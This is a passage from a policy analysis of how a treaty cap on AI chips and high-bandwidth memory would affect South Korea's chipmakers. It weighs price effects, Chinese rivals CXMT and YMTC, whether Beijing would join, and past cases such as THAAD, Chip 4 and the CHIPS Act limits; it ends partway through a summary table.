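Rising DRAM prices and lower output could soften the loss. TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise each quarter until mid-2027 and then rise slowly or level off, for a total increase of 8% to 31% over the year. If prices were 23% below that path, DRAM would end the year between 17% cheaper than at the end of 2026 and about the same price. The firms could also limit the fall in prices by starting production on fewer wafers. SK Hynix says it will install equipment in its new plants only as demand requires, though each firm would again prefer the others to limit their output.

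HBM's own price would rise too, but only after a delay, because SK Hynix has already agreed 2027 prices and volumes with its main customers. If HBM buyers are as insensitive to price as other memory buyers, the price could more than double in later contracts, cutting the total loss to 5% or less. Demand seems strong enough to support such a rise. SK Hynix says buyers are asking for more than twice the HBM it can supply, though customers often over-order in a shortage. Some buyers also plan to move from stacks of twelve chips to stacks of eight, which would make 50% more stacks from the same number of memory chips. That would hold the price down and, if the cap counted memory chips or bits, let AI companies build more processors within the limit.

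An HBM cap would give Chinese buyers cheaper memory, and they would lose very little because they buy almost no Korean HBM. Much of the money Korea lost would be saved by Chinese phone makers and cloud companies, and by similar buyers elsewhere. Seoul's reason to object would therefore be lower prices for ordinary DRAM rather than China, and it could ask the cap's sponsors to compensate it for the lost revenue.

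### Leading-edge logic

A cap on leading-edge logic would affect a much smaller Korean business, since Samsung has only about 6% of the world's contract chipmaking revenue. This business was losing money as recently as the third quarter of 2025. That quarter, it also took record orders, led by its 2-nanometre process, and cut its losses significantly, according to Financial News' *Samsung Electronics* (2025).

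Samsung has planned for growth in both Korea and the United States. It planned to increase 2-nanometre production at the end of 2025, and in 2026 to supply base dies for HBM4 and open its plant at Taylor, Texas (Samsung, 2025). S&P Global (2026) reported that by May 2026 Samsung's advanced lines were busy with orders for AI and other high-performance chips, and that the company expected to start making phone processors on a second version of the 2-nanometre process later that year.

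Tesla is Taylor's most important customer. In July 2025 Samsung signed a contract worth about $16.5 billion, running to the end of 2033, to make Tesla's AI6 chip there. Three months later, TrendForce's *Samsung 3Q Profit Hits 3-Year High on Memory, Foundry* (2025) cited reports that Samsung would also make Tesla's AI5 at Taylor, on the 2-nanometre process. These orders are important for Samsung's contract chipmaking business but small for the company as a whole. The entire $16.5 billion, spread over eight years, is about 15% of its chip division's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

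Samsung doesn't publish how much contract chipmaking it does for Chinese customers, but it made Baidu's first Kunlun AI chip on a 14-nanometre process. Since January 2025, American rules have treated logic chips made for such customers at 16 nanometres or below as restricted AI chips unless the maker can show otherwise. Samsung can still make some phone and other chips for Chinese firms, but it has largely lost the chance to make their AI processors. Because American rules already block most of what a cap on leading-edge logic chips would deny China, Seoul would probably lose little goodwill in Beijing over one.

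A cap could seriously limit future growth. If it gave each firm a quota based on past output, Samsung, which has been winning customers, would stay a distant second to TSMC for as long as the agreement lasted. The Korean government has also been trying to reduce the country's dependence on memory chips. It hopes to attract $413 billion of private investment by 2047 to a chip cluster south of Seoul, with 16 new plants, according to *South Korea AI Semiconductor*, a market guide from the US government's International Trade Administration. Some of those plants would make memory, but a cap on logic chips would take away much of the reason for building the others.

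Higher prices would offset part of this, because TSMC could not expand either and customers short of wafers would pay Samsung more. Samsung could also protect its HBM production, because base dies need very few wafers. If a base die is about the size of the memory chips above it, one logic wafer supplies enough base dies for the stacks made from a dozen DRAM wafers. If the agreement counted wafers by territory, output from Samsung's Taylor plant would count against the American allowance, leaving Korea's for the plants at home. Seoul would still have good reason to ask for a quota with room to grow, for reasons that have almost nothing to do with China.

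### The figures that would settle it

The most useful figure would be the price elasticity of demand for each group of buyers. Samsung and SK Hynix could estimate it from their own records of how many bits phone, PC and server makers bought as prices rose through 2026, provided they allowed for orders that customers placed early or twice. If the elasticity for servers were well below 1 in magnitude, a freeze on all DRAM would make Korea money, while a freeze on HBM alone would require compensation.

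A negotiator would also want to know how much ordinary DRAM and NAND data-centre operators buy for each AI processor, because the more they buy, the more a cap on processors would reduce demand for that memory. If most of the ordinary memory Korea sells to cloud companies is bought to go with AI processors, Korea could not make the gains in the table above under any cap that really slows data-centre construction.

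The long-term contracts are the easiest evidence to get, since Seoul could ask its two companies for them. Their price ceilings would show how much of a price rise the firms could collect, and their clauses on government orders would show whether the firms could deliver less without returning deposits or paying damages. Profit per wafer for HBM4 and DDR5 on the 2027 terms would replace the rough comparison from list prices. For logic, Samsung would need to disclose its contract sales by customer's country and by process. If Chinese customers took a large share of its 2-nanometre wafers, a cap on logic output would carry more risk with Beijing than it now appears to.

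## Whether China's own chipmakers would be inside the cap

A cap on all DRAM would earn Korea the most if every maker obeyed it, but China's makers might not. CXMT, which makes DRAM, and YMTC, which makes mostly NAND flash, could then sell to customers that Samsung and SK Hynix had to turn away. Both are already strong enough in ordinary memory for the South Korean government to worry about losing those customers. They have barely started on HBM, so Korea has less to lose to them in that market.

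### CXMT's rise in DRAM

CXMT had 9.5% of the world's DRAM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, behind Samsung, SK Hynix and Micron, according to TrendForce figures reported by 권. Counterpoint puts its share at 9% in the third quarter, up from 5% a year earlier (박, 2026, *中 CXMT, 3분기 D램 점유율 9%…1년 만에 두 배 가까이 성장*).

Part of that rise probably comes from prices. CXMT sells hardly any HBM, and ordinary DRAM has risen in price faster than HBM, so CXMT's share of revenue would have grown even if its share of output hadn't. Counterpoint thinks CXMT's revenue share could fall again as Samsung and SK Hynix sell more HBM4.

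But CXMT has also built a lot of capacity. CRN Asia's *China's memory makers are playing a long game and it's working* reports that it could start about 100,000 wafers a month at the beginning of 2024 and 290,000 by the end of 2025. That is growth of about 70% a year. Expansion then seems to have slowed sharply. Borecraft's blog post *YMTC and CXMT are pouring memory capacity into the price spike* (2026) gives a target of only about 300,000 for 2026.

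Lack of money can't be the reason. CXMT made a net profit of 77.6 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to TrendForce's *CXMT Gross Margin Hits 87% in Q2 to Rival Memory Giants* (2026). That is more than two and a half times the 29.5 billion yuan it had planned to raise by selling shares, a figure from Jiemian's *China memory chipmakers expand capacity as prices rebound, supply tightens*. American controls on chipmaking tools are a likelier constraint.

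### YMTC's challenge in NAND

YMTC is closer to the top of its market. It shipped 14% of the world's NAND by bits in the second quarter, compared with 25% for Samsung and 22% for SK Hynix, according to Counterpoint figures in China Economic Review's *China's YMTC takes place among global top three flash-memory suppliers* (2026). *中 YMTC, IPO로 삼성·SK 추격 가속…낸드 출하량 세계 3위* (권, 2026) reports that a later Counterpoint count put YMTC's share at 16.5%. YMTC ranks lower by revenue than by volume because it sells few of the expensive drives that data centres buy. In China it has passed Samsung.

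YMTC has told investors that it aims to be the world's largest NAND maker by the end of 2027, according to *中 YMTC "내년 세계 낸드 1위 목표"…삼성전자·SK하이닉스 추격* (권, 2026). It wants to raise 33 billion yuan from a share sale and spend 20.8 billion of that on production lines. It also reportedly aims for a 20% market share in the long run, which wouldn't put it first unless Samsung's share fell considerably.

Korean firms may now need YMTC's technology. Samsung and SK Hynix have traditionally built NAND cells on top of the circuits that control them, but as chips approach 400 layers, the stress of the stack can damage those circuits. YMTC makes the cells and circuits on separate wafers and then bonds them, a method it calls Xtacking. 凤凰网's *400层闪存遇瓶颈，日媒称三星与SK海力士向长江存储寻求混合键合专利授权* (2026) cites a Nikkei Asia report that both Korean firms have licensed parts of Xtacking in exchange for rights to some of their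 own patents. TechPowerUp's *Samsung and SK hynix to License YMTC's Xtacking Technology*, describing the same report, says they are still exploring a license. None of the three companies has confirmed a deal.

YMTC's lead in patents makes a deal plausible. It published 119 patents on this kind of bonding between 2017 and January 2024, compared with 83 for Samsung and 11 for SK Hynix. But the Korean firms are still ahead in finished products. YMTC is mass-producing 267-layer chips, while at a 2026 industry conference Samsung showed a chip with more than 400 layers and SK Hynix showed one with 375.

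Most forms of cap would not limit NAND, so YMTC would matter to Seoul mainly if a cap froze new plants or tools, or if YMTC moved into DRAM, which it is already preparing to do. About half the capacity of its new plant will go to DRAM, according to a Nikkei report cited in Tom's Hardware's *China's CXMT and YMTC to memory output*, and it is working with partners on assembling HBM.

A freeze on tools would slow both companies less than it would have a few years ago. Chinese machines made up 35% of the tools installed in Chinese chip plants in 2025, up from 25% a year earlier, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews. They accounted for only 23% of the plants' spending on new tools, probably because Chinese toolmakers sell mostly the cheaper kinds. Chinese toolmakers are weakest in lithography, although Fortune's *CXMT's blockbuster IPO will test whether China's memory makers are ready* (2026)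 cites a report that a Chinese company has begun making an immersion machine.

### How far China's AI chips depend on foreign HBM

China's AI chipmakers depend heavily on HBM from abroad. Nobody has published the exact share, but *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM* (Downing, 2026) reported in late November that no Chinese maker was yet producing HBM in volume. The main uncertainty is Huawei, which sells chips with HBM under its own name but doesn't say who makes that HBM.

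For a long time Huawei drew on a stockpile of Samsung HBM built up before the American controls, according to SemiWiki (2026). If Samsung did ship 7 million stacks to China in the last weeks before the controls took effect, that would have been enough for nearly 900,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C processors, which use eight stacks each.

Those stocks no longer seem to be enough. Chinese firms have been buying HBM through unofficial channels at several times the normal price, according to Reuters' *China's CXMT to start advanced AI memory production despite poor yields* (2026). Huawei and three other Chinese designers have raised their AI chip prices by 20% to 50%. Popa's *CXMT to start AI memory production* (2026) reports that one of them, Cambricon, missed sales expectations as its chip supply tightened.

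CXMT is China's best hope for a domestic supply of HBM. In late October it planned to begin limited production of HBM3E within two months, although only 20% to 30% of its chips worked, compared with around 70% at SK Hynix. One of Reuters' sources said that CXMT's HBM3E performed more like SK Hynix's older HBM3 and would cost more than foreign HBM3E.

Low yields make HBM expensive to produce, but CXMT could still supply a lot of it if buyers were desperate enough. Borecraft reports that CXMT is moving about 60,000 wafers a month to HBM3. If each wafer held enough memory chips for 40 stacks, as in the earlier estimate for Korean wafers, and a quarter of the stacks worked, CXMT would make about 7 million stacks a year, as many as Samsung reportedly shipped in its rush. The true figure would be lower, since CXMT's older process fits less memory on a wafer, and "limited production" is far below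 60,000 wafers a month. Still, a cap might not be able to rely for long on China's HBM shortage to hold back Chinese AI.

### If China opposed the cap

Beijing would have the most reason to oppose a cap on all DRAM, or any cap that reserved the remaining chips for America's allies. If Beijing rejected such a cap, CXMT could keep growing while Samsung and SK Hynix did not.

Suppose CXMT makes 9% of the world's DRAM today and its output grows by 50% a year, more slowly than its capacity grew in 2024 and 2025. If all other producers grew by 25% a year without a cap, CXMT's share would be about 15% after three years. If a cap froze the output of every producer except CXMT, its share would be 25%.

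Korea would also gain less from the cap. The 25% gain in the earlier example, from a one-year freeze at an elasticity of -0.5, assumed that every maker obeyed. If CXMT were outside the cap and grew by 50%, the gain would be about 19%. CXMT's revenue would be nearly 50% higher than it would have been without the cap, for the same number of chips.

Kim Yang-paeng of KIET told 권 that China's progress doesn't seriously threaten Korean exports, because demand for chips keeps growing. That reasoning would no longer hold under a DRAM ceiling that exempted Chinese makers, because only they would be free to meet any further growth in demand.

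Some of the new customers might not be Chinese. A person in the Korean industry told 권 that CXMT and YMTC are busy supplying their home market, and that the real danger will come if they can sell to the West. Li names Apple and Tesla among the American technology companies already looking for other DRAM suppliers. A shortage created by treaty would give these companies a strong reason to buy from CXMT. Samsung and SK Hynix would find it hard to win them back, particularly if they had redesigned products around Chinese chips.

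Chinese makers would also gain time to catch up. CXMT is at least one generation behind in HBM, and Korea's lead depends on moving to the next generation before its rivals catch up. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues restricts research into better components for AI chips, so Korean engineers might have to stop at about HBM4 while CXMT's engineers carried on.

The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which drafted the treaty, expects that firms in member countries would lose business to less careful rivals outside and would lobby their governments against joining. Its remedies include banning imports of AI services from countries that stay out and restricting those countries' access to supplies for making AI chips. Neither measure would stop a Chinese phone maker, or Apple, from buying ordinary memory from CXMT. A cap on DRAM would need a separate trade rule, which South Korea would have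 to help enforce against China, its largest chip customer.

An HBM cap would damage Korea much less, even if Beijing opposed it. Korean firms sell almost no HBM directly to China, so CXMT could take few Chinese customers from them. Nvidia is also unlikely to want CXMT's HBM, which costs more and performs worse. The cap would move more Korean wafers into ordinary DRAM, CXMT's main business, but this would hardly hurt CXMT. If the price of ordinary DRAM fell by 23%, as in the earlier example of an HBM cap, CXMT's gross margin would fall from about 90% to about 86%.

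If Beijing opposed an HBM cap, it could still punish Seoul for joining. Seoul would then worry more about pressure on the Korean plants in China, and on Korean sales of ordinary memory, than about competition from CXMT.

### If China stayed out but tolerated the cap

Beijing might tolerate a cap it had not signed, especially one on HBM, which would slow American AI companies while China's own HBM output kept rising. In that case Seoul would no longer have to fear retaliation, but it would still have to expect its firms to lose market share. Under a DRAM ceiling, CXMT would reach the same 25% whether or not Chinese officials objected to the agreement.

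Seoul could ask for a clause that raised the agreement's limits if producers outside it grew too much. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 had such a clause, which let Britain, the United States and Japan exceed their warship limits if a country not bound by those limits built enough to threaten them. A similar clause for memory would protect Samsung and SK Hynix, but it would also let Beijing loosen the cap for everyone by building more plants.

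Washington also has reason to dislike a cap that leaves out China's chipmakers, because it would hold back American companies while Huawei remained free to grow. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that an American pause might gain only about six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up, though China's shortage of HBM might lengthen that a little. Such a cap could perhaps last a year or two while negotiators tried to bring China in, but the United States seems unlikely to sponsor it for longer. Seoul would be unwise to give up market share for an agreement that Washington might soon abandon.

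### If China joined and admitted inspectors

A cap that covered every maker would probably protect Korea's lead. If each country's quota followed its past output, CXMT would keep about 9% of DRAM and China would get almost no HBM quota. Samsung and SK Hynix would no longer have to worry about a state-backed rival adding capacity during a slump.

Those advantages for Korea are also reasons for Beijing to refuse. Sinolytics' *Chinese memory chips* reports that the local government in Hefei, where CXMT is based, put up 80% of the company's first 18 billion yuan and supported it through years of losses. It would be odd for China to accept fourth place in DRAM, or third in NAND, just as its companies had become very profitable. An HBM cap would be even worse for China, because it would remain dependent on Korea for a part it has spent years trying to make itself.

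Beijing would be more likely to ask for a growing quota. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, gave developing countries ten extra years to comply. China still did not join until 1991, after the members had agreed on a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Chipmaking matters far more to Beijing than those chemicals did, so it would probably ask for more.

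Seoul might find a growing Chinese quota easier to accept if the total cap grew too. In an example where Korea starts with 83% of world HBM output and Micron with 17%, suppose the cap rose by 2% a year and all of the increase went to China. After five years, China would have about 9% of the total. Korea's share would fall to 75%, but Korea would not have to cut production. If the cap stayed fixed, Korea and Micron would have to cut output to give China the same share.

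China could also increase its output under the cap, depending on what the cap counts. If it limited HBM wafers and CXMT raised its yield from 25% to SK Hynix's 70%, CXMT could make nearly three times as many working chips from the same number of wafers. A limit on finished stacks would prevent this. Beijing should therefore prefer a cap on wafers, and Seoul a cap on stacks. Seoul might still concede, because a counting rule that favors China is easier to defend at home than an openly larger Chinese quota.

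Beijing might instead accept a small quota in return for permission to buy Korean HBM. That would suit Seoul well, because it would turn a future competitor into a customer. But Beijing would then rely on foreign suppliers for HBM, which Washington has already cut off once, so it would want a firm guarantee.

Inspections would also cause problems. Scher and colleagues expect each side to assume that the other is hiding chips, and American inspectors would want to trace things like Huawei's unexplained HBM. Korean companies would worry about inspectors taking trade secrets home. Prosecutors in Seoul believe that Samsung's 18-nanometre DRAM process, developed over five years at a cost of about 1.6 trillion won, ended up at CXMT, according to 권 (2026), in *HBM 잘나가자 삼성·SK하이닉스에 특허공세…美 소송부터 中 기술유출까지*. The leaked material reportedly covered about 600 manufacturing steps. A former Samsung researcher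 who helped to found CXMT testified in August that its chief executive and other leaders had tried to obtain it. After that, Samsung would be reluctant to let Chinese inspectors onto its HBM lines. Inspectors who only counted finished stacks leaving the plant would learn much less, which is another reason for Seoul to prefer a limit on stacks.

### How likely Beijing is to join

Under the draft treaty, no production cap could start without Beijing's consent. Article III requires the Executive Council, which the United States and China would at first share, to agree unanimously before it takes any new decision. Either country can also veto proposals from the treaty's technical body. Scher and colleagues concede that their draft treaty would give up America's lead in AI, which might appeal to Beijing even more than the council seat.

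The same rule would make a cap hard to change later. If China accepted a low limit and then asked for a higher one, the United States could refuse. China therefore has reason to negotiate a growing quota before it signs, and South Korea's future market share could depend on what the two powers agree. The council may invite other countries to join its discussions, but they would have no vote. South Korea would also need to secure its terms before signing, while both powers still needed its HBM plants.

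Diplomacy is nowhere near this point. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China's account referred to keeping AI "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). The American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America (2026).

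None of these talks is known to have covered how many chips anyone makes. When Chinese officials talk about limits on chips, they usually mean American limits on what China can buy. They asked for relief from the HBM controls in the 2025 trade talks and attacked the MATCH Act in 2026. Premier Li Qiang told a conference in Shanghai in July 2025 that a shortage of chips was holding AI back. Given that complaint, China will probably not propose a worldwide limit on chips. It might still accept one if it came to fear advanced AI more than falling behind, or if the limit restricted the United States more than China.

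For now, Seoul has to assume that China would start outside any cap. That could change through a gradual approach like the one Scher and colleagues recommend, which begins with openness and confidence-building and adds restrictions later. The new dialogue and the incident channel somewhat resemble that first step. If the talks turn to production, the two powers will probably ask for figures on HBM output before they discuss a limit, and most of those figures would have to come from Samsung and SK Hynix.

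## What Seoul did when Washington and Beijing pulled in different directions

Neither Washington nor Beijing is known to have asked South Korea to limit how many AI chips or how much HBM it makes, so the best guide to how Seoul would respond is how it has handled other requests that put it between them. Since 2016 it has usually given Washington at least part of what it wanted, bargained over the terms, and told Beijing that China was not the target. Most of those requests concerned weapons, customers or plants in China. One, a condition on American subsidies, limited production, and Korean chipmakers accepted it fairly calmly.

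### The missile-defence dispute of 2016 and 2017

In July 2016 Seoul and Washington announced that they would station an American missile-defence system, Terminal High Altitude Area Defense (THAAD), in South Korea. Beijing objected, partly because the system's radar might see into mainland China and weaken its nuclear deterrent, as *Chinese Economic Coercion during the THAAD Dispute* explains. Beijing retaliated mostly through trade, which had nothing to do with the dispute.

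China stopped its travel agencies from selling tours to South Korea. The National Assembly's Budget Office estimated that this cost the tourism industry 7.5 trillion won ($6.8 billion) from January to September 2017, according to The Korea Times' *Damage from China's ban on South Korean tours estimated at 7.5 tln won*. The office thought the loss might be smaller because more visitors came from other countries (Yicai Global's *China's Anti-THAAD Campaign Cost South Korea Almost USD7 Billion*). After Lotte gave up a golf course for the missile site, 87 of its 99 hypermarkets in China closed, and the company put its losses at about 1 trillion won, according to CGTN's *S. Korean businesses look to recover from Chinese THAAD boycott*. Hyundai and Kia's sales fell 47% in the first half of 2017, which CSDS (2023) attributes to boycotts, though Chinese carmakers were also winning customers from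 them.

Beijing left memory chips alone. South Korea's total exports to China rose by about 14% in 2017, led by chips, because Chinese factories needed the memory and had few other places to buy it. Chinese consumers, by contrast, could easily holiday in Thailand or buy a different car instead. The dispute is therefore weaker evidence that Beijing would target Korean memory than its frequent mention suggests. It does show that Beijing will punish industries unconnected with a dispute, so Seoul could agree to an HBM cap and see the damage fall on cosmetics or tourism. The sums at stake were also much smaller than today's chip trade. At the August 2026 rate, Korea sells $6.8 billion of chips to China and Hong Kong in about nine days.

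South Korea deployed the THAAD missile battery that Washington wanted. Moon Jae-in, who became president in May 2017, delayed part of the deployment for an environmental review, then completed it in September after further North Korean weapons tests. In October, Seoul and Beijing agreed to restore normal exchanges. Seoul's side of the settlement became known as the "three nos": no more THAAD batteries, no joining an American missile-defence network, and no military alliance with the United States and Japan.

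The two governments still disagree about whether these were promises. The Korean foreign ministry's statement recorded only that China had "expressed concerns" and Korea had "explained its positions", according to Daum's *Beijing wags finger at Seoul on Thaad, Three Nos*. Foreign Minister Kang Kyung-wha told parliament that Seoul had merely repeated its existing policy (The Korea Post). Beijing insists that the two sides reached an agreement, as Jeong reports in *China Responds to THAAD 'Three No's Agreement' Denial*. The settlement had not yet restored normal economic relations in January 2018, according to Stangarone (2018) in *South Korean Losses from China’s THAAD Retaliation Continue to Grow*.

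Seoul could not handle an output cap this way, because a cap needs a published number and inspectors to check it. Seoul could still give Beijing vague assurances about related matters, such as saying it has no plans to extend an HBM cap to ordinary DRAM.

### The four-party chip group

In March 2022 Washington proposed a semiconductor group with South Korea, Japan and Taiwan, usually called Chip 4. China and Hong Kong were then buying more than half of Korea's chip exports and the United States only 7.7%, according to Sheen. Washington wanted an answer by the end of August. Japan and Taiwan responded positively. Seoul was still considering, apparently in part because Beijing objects to groups that treat Taiwan as a country (Asia Economy's *US Asks South Korea for Response on Joining 'Chip 4 Alliance'*). *Korea still balks at joining US-led chip alliance* (Baek, 2022) reported that Seoul feared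 China would retaliate as it had over THAAD.

In August 2022 Seoul agreed to attend a preliminary meeting of the "Chip 4" group. Foreign Minister Park Jin told his Chinese counterpart, Wang Yi, in Qingdao that the decision was not meant to exclude or target any country (The Korea Daily, *Park tries to assuage Wang on chips in Qingdao*, 2022). Korean officials called the group a "consultative body" and avoided the word "alliance" (South China Morning Post). The industry minister, Lee Chang-yang, admitted that China might retaliate but thought it would depend on what the group decided (The Korea Daily, *Korea joining ‘Chip 4’ meeting despite Beijing’s opposition*). That September Kyung Kye-hyun, then head of Samsung's chip business, said Seoul should seek China's understanding before negotiating with Washington.

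In *Preliminary 'Chip 4' meeting expected next week as China monitors*, Jo (2022) expected the first Chip 4 meeting in late September. Senior officials from the four members met by video in February 2023, but the group never set binding rules, and Beijing did not retaliate nearly as heavily as it had in 2017.

Seoul's stated reason for attending was to influence the group from the start. It might well join talks on a cap for the same reason, since it could then argue over what the agreement counts and which plants it covers without yet promising to cut anything. Its early attendance would therefore not be good evidence to a sponsor that it would sign.

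### A limit on wafers in return for subsidies

The US CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 offered subsidies to companies that built chip plants in the United States. In March 2023 the Commerce Department proposed limiting recipients' expansion of advanced chip capacity in China to 5% over ten years, and their spending on such expansion to $100,000. Sheen estimated that Samsung and SK Hynix had each invested more than $30 billion in China, compared with the $17 billion Samsung then planned to spend on its plant at Taylor, Texas.

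The Korean government filed a formal objection, asking Washington not to place an "unreasonable burden" on companies that invested in the United States (The Korea Daily's *Korea asks U.S. to reconsider slashing Korean chipmakers in China*). The government and the industry also asked Washington to double the permitted expansion, and Samsung sent its own comments on the rule's terminology, according to Asia Economy's *Korea Submits Opinions on Semiconductor Act to US*. The final rule, released that September, dropped the $100,000 limit and measured capacity by the year instead of the month (Ramage, in *Korea’s CHIPS Concerns are Mildly Assuaged*), but it kept the 5% limit on expansion. The Korean industry found 5% acceptable, according to Asia Economy's *Korean Semiconductor Industry*. Samsung and SK Hynix both later took US subsidies.

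This case most resembles an output cap, since Korean companies agreed to limit production capacity for ten years. They probably found this easy because the limit is measured in wafers. Sheen noted at the time that Washington had decided not to object to better technology at the plants. Samsung's upgrade at Xi'an, which The Diplomat describes as a move from 128 to 286 layers, could therefore more than double the bits on each converted wafer without breaking the limit. Because capacity is measured by the year, a company can also produce more in good months and less in bad ones.

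The 5% limit may be more restrictive now. SK Hynix's plan to add about 30,000 wafers a month at Dalian looks hard to fit within it, if the rule applies to that plant in the usual way. The rule might also explain why Samsung took care to tell Reuters that its upgrade at Xi'an would not expand capacity.

The precedent suggests that Korean firms will accept a ceiling on wafers if someone pays them and they can keep improving their chips. It is much weaker evidence about a ceiling on bits or HBM stacks, which would take away that freedom. The earlier ceiling also covered only plants in China, so Samsung and SK Hynix could build as much as they liked in Korea, where they wanted to build anyway.

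### Requests about Micron and chipmaking tools

In April 2023, shortly before President Yoon Suk-yeol's state visit, the White House reportedly asked Seoul to urge Samsung and SK Hynix not to replace Micron's lost sales if China restricted the company (Asia Economy's *US*). Micron then earned about a quarter of its revenue in China and Hong Kong. Beijing imposed the restriction in May.

An analysis in Asia Economy's *'US-China Tech Competition Battlefield'* gave several reasons why Korean firms would struggle to comply. Memory sales fluctuate so much that it would be hard to choose a base period for deciding what counted as replacing Micron. Refusing Chinese orders would hurt the companies during a slump and could expose them to antitrust suits. Any agreement to preserve existing market shares would therefore have to be between governments. Negotiators setting quotas for an output cap would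 face almost the same problems.

Seoul never said clearly in public whether South Korean companies could replace Micron's sales after China's ban on Micron. The Financial Times reported in May that Seoul had signalled it would let them, but the government replied that it had not announced a formal position (BusinessMirror (2023)). An unnamed source then told Bloomberg that Seoul would not encourage its firms to take Micron's share, because it saw the ban as an attempt to divide South Korea from the United States (South China Morning Post). Both reports could be true, since a government can allow sales without encouraging them. Samsung and SK Hynix had no comment, according to BusinessWorld's *China’s Micron ban highlights chipmakers’ dilemma as Sino-U.S. tensions grow*.

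The sales figures also leave it unclear how much of Micron's business in China went to Korean companies. SK Hynix's revenue in China more than doubled, from about 3.9 trillion won in the first half of 2023 to 8.6 trillion a year later. But memory prices were recovering, and the company's total revenue rose even faster, from 12.4 trillion to 28.9 trillion, so China's share slipped from 31% to 30%. That looks more like a general recovery than a rush to replace Micron, although SK Hynix was also selling more HBM to American customers, which would have lowered China's share even if the company was taking business from Micron there. Korea's total chip sales to China were worth about the same in 2025 as in 2022. Micron did lose business in China, and by late 2025 it was withdrawing from the Chinese market for data-centre memory. Some of that business surely went to Korean companies, but CXMT and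 YMTC were competing for it too.

Seoul was similarly noncommittal in 2024, when Washington pressed it to tighten controls on chip technology going to China. Trade minister Cheong Inkyo told reporters that South Korea was reviewing its controls through a multinational framework. That approach might have complicated the American effort (Fortune, 2024). This time the delay visibly hurt South Korea. When Washington exempted some countries from its rules on foreign-made tools that December, it left South Korea out, so Korean toolmakers came directly under the rules.

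### Hanwha Ocean and the 2025 trade deal

Hanwha Ocean, a large Korean shipbuilder, owns a shipyard in Philadelphia. In 2025 Seoul offered to help revive American shipbuilding as part of its tariff negotiations with Washington, which was targeting Chinese shipping and shipbuilding with a trade investigation and port fees. On 14 October China's commerce ministry barred organisations and individuals in China from dealing with five of Hanwha's American units, citing their involvement in the American action (*China sanctions five U.S. subsidiaries of Hanwha Ocean over shipbuilding dispute* (2025)). Hanwha Ocean's shares fell sharply that day, according to RTHK's *Five Hanwha units sanctioned over US move on ships* (2025).

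President Lee's government brought up the sanctions when Xi Jinping visited South Korea a few weeks later. But Beijing suspended them in response to an American concession. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce's *Decision on Suspending the Implementation of Countermeasures Against Five U.S.-Related Subsidiaries* (2025) cites Washington's one-year suspension of its own shipping measures from 10 November, and suspends the Chinese sanctions from the same date. In November 2026 Beijing extended the suspension by only two months, again as part of its understanding with Washington (Xinhua's *China extends suspension of countermeasures against Hanwha Ocean's five U.S.-linked subsidiaries* (2026)). Unless Beijing extends it again, the sanctions could return around 10 January 2027.

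The episode gives some support to the forecast that an agreement between Washington and Beijing would decide Seoul's response. Beijing punished a Korean company over a quarrel with Washington and relented when the quarrel eased. Seoul seems to have had little influence over either decision.

The trade deal Seoul and Washington concluded in late 2025 cut the American tariff on Korean goods from 25% to 15%. In return, South Korea promised to invest $350 billion in the United States, at most $20 billion a year, according to The Korea Herald's *Govt, industry discuss US tariffs targeting excess capacity* (2026). AMRO notes that the deal also promises Korea terms on chips no less favourable than those offered to its major competitors, which in practice mainly means Taiwan.

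That clause protects Korea's position relative to its rivals but doesn't set a tariff rate. In September 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that companies making chips in the United States would be exempt from a planned chip tariff and others would have to pay it. The Korean presidential office replied that it would do its utmost to protect Korean companies, and the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn expected Seoul to seek an exemption or a transition period. Seoul might want a similar clause in an output cap, promising that no other chipmaking country would get a more generous quota. That request would be reasonable, but it would be incompatible with the growing quota that Beijing would probably want for CXMT.

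### President Lee's dealings with Beijing

Lee Jae Myung became president in June 2025 and set out to repair relations with China. He met Xi in the Korean city of Gyeongju that autumn, in Beijing in January 2026, and in Shenzhen on 18 November 2026, according to *Presidents Lee, Xi conclude negotiations on services, investment* (2026). At the third meeting, the two sides finished negotiations, begun in 2018, to extend their free trade agreement to services and investment. Lee said efforts to restore relations fully were "firmly on track" and trade had grown by nearly 50% in the first half of the year (Yi, *Lee asks Xi's 'constructive role' over Korean Peninsula issues*, 2026). Higher memory chip prices probably explain much of that growth.

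Lee also asked Xi to play a constructive role on North Korea, and Xi expressed support for talks between Washington and Pyongyang. North Korea gives Seoul a reason to stay on good terms with Beijing even if Samsung and SK Hynix sold all their plants in China. Studies of chip exposure tend to leave this reason out.

Days before the Shenzhen meeting, South Korea had joined the United States, Japan, Australia and others in a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. 송 (2026), in *美, 韓·日 등 9개 동맹국과 中 견제할 AI 공급망 보호 협정 체결*, calls it the San Francisco Declaration and says it is meant to keep AI technology and its foundations out of hostile hands. According to 박, the ten countries agreed to identify technologies and infrastructure that need protection, and to respond to technology leaks and economic coercion. Korean news reports openly described the declaration as a check on China. Xi still met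 Lee and completed the trade negotiations.

Beijing may have reacted so mildly because the declaration, as the Korean press describes it, doesn't require anyone to stop selling anything. A cap on ordinary DRAM would affect Chinese buyers immediately, so Xi's response to the declaration is a poor guide to how he would react to such a cap. It is a somewhat better guide to how he would react to an HBM cap, which would take very little from China.

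Lee's government has also begun involving chipmakers more closely in its diplomacy. In April 2026 the industry ministry held its first dialogue on trade security with semiconductor, AI and quantum technology companies to bring their concerns into international negotiations, according to the Korean newspaper ETNews. When Trump and Xi met that September, they left the controls on AI chips and chipmaking tools unresolved, and Edaily's *미중 회담서 빠진 반도체 합의…K메모리 '안도 반 긴장 반'* (2026) described Korean memory makers as half relieved and half tense.

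### How far the cases fit a pattern

Observers usually describe Seoul as complying late and in part, bargaining privately for exemptions, and avoiding public commitments. This description fits some of the cases in which Washington wanted something from Seoul better than others.

| Case | What Washington got | What Seoul sought | Public commitment by Seoul |
|---|---|---|---|
| THAAD, 2016–17 | The whole battery | An end to Chinese retaliation | Yes |
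| Chip 4, 2022 | Attendance | A looser group with no named target | Avoided |
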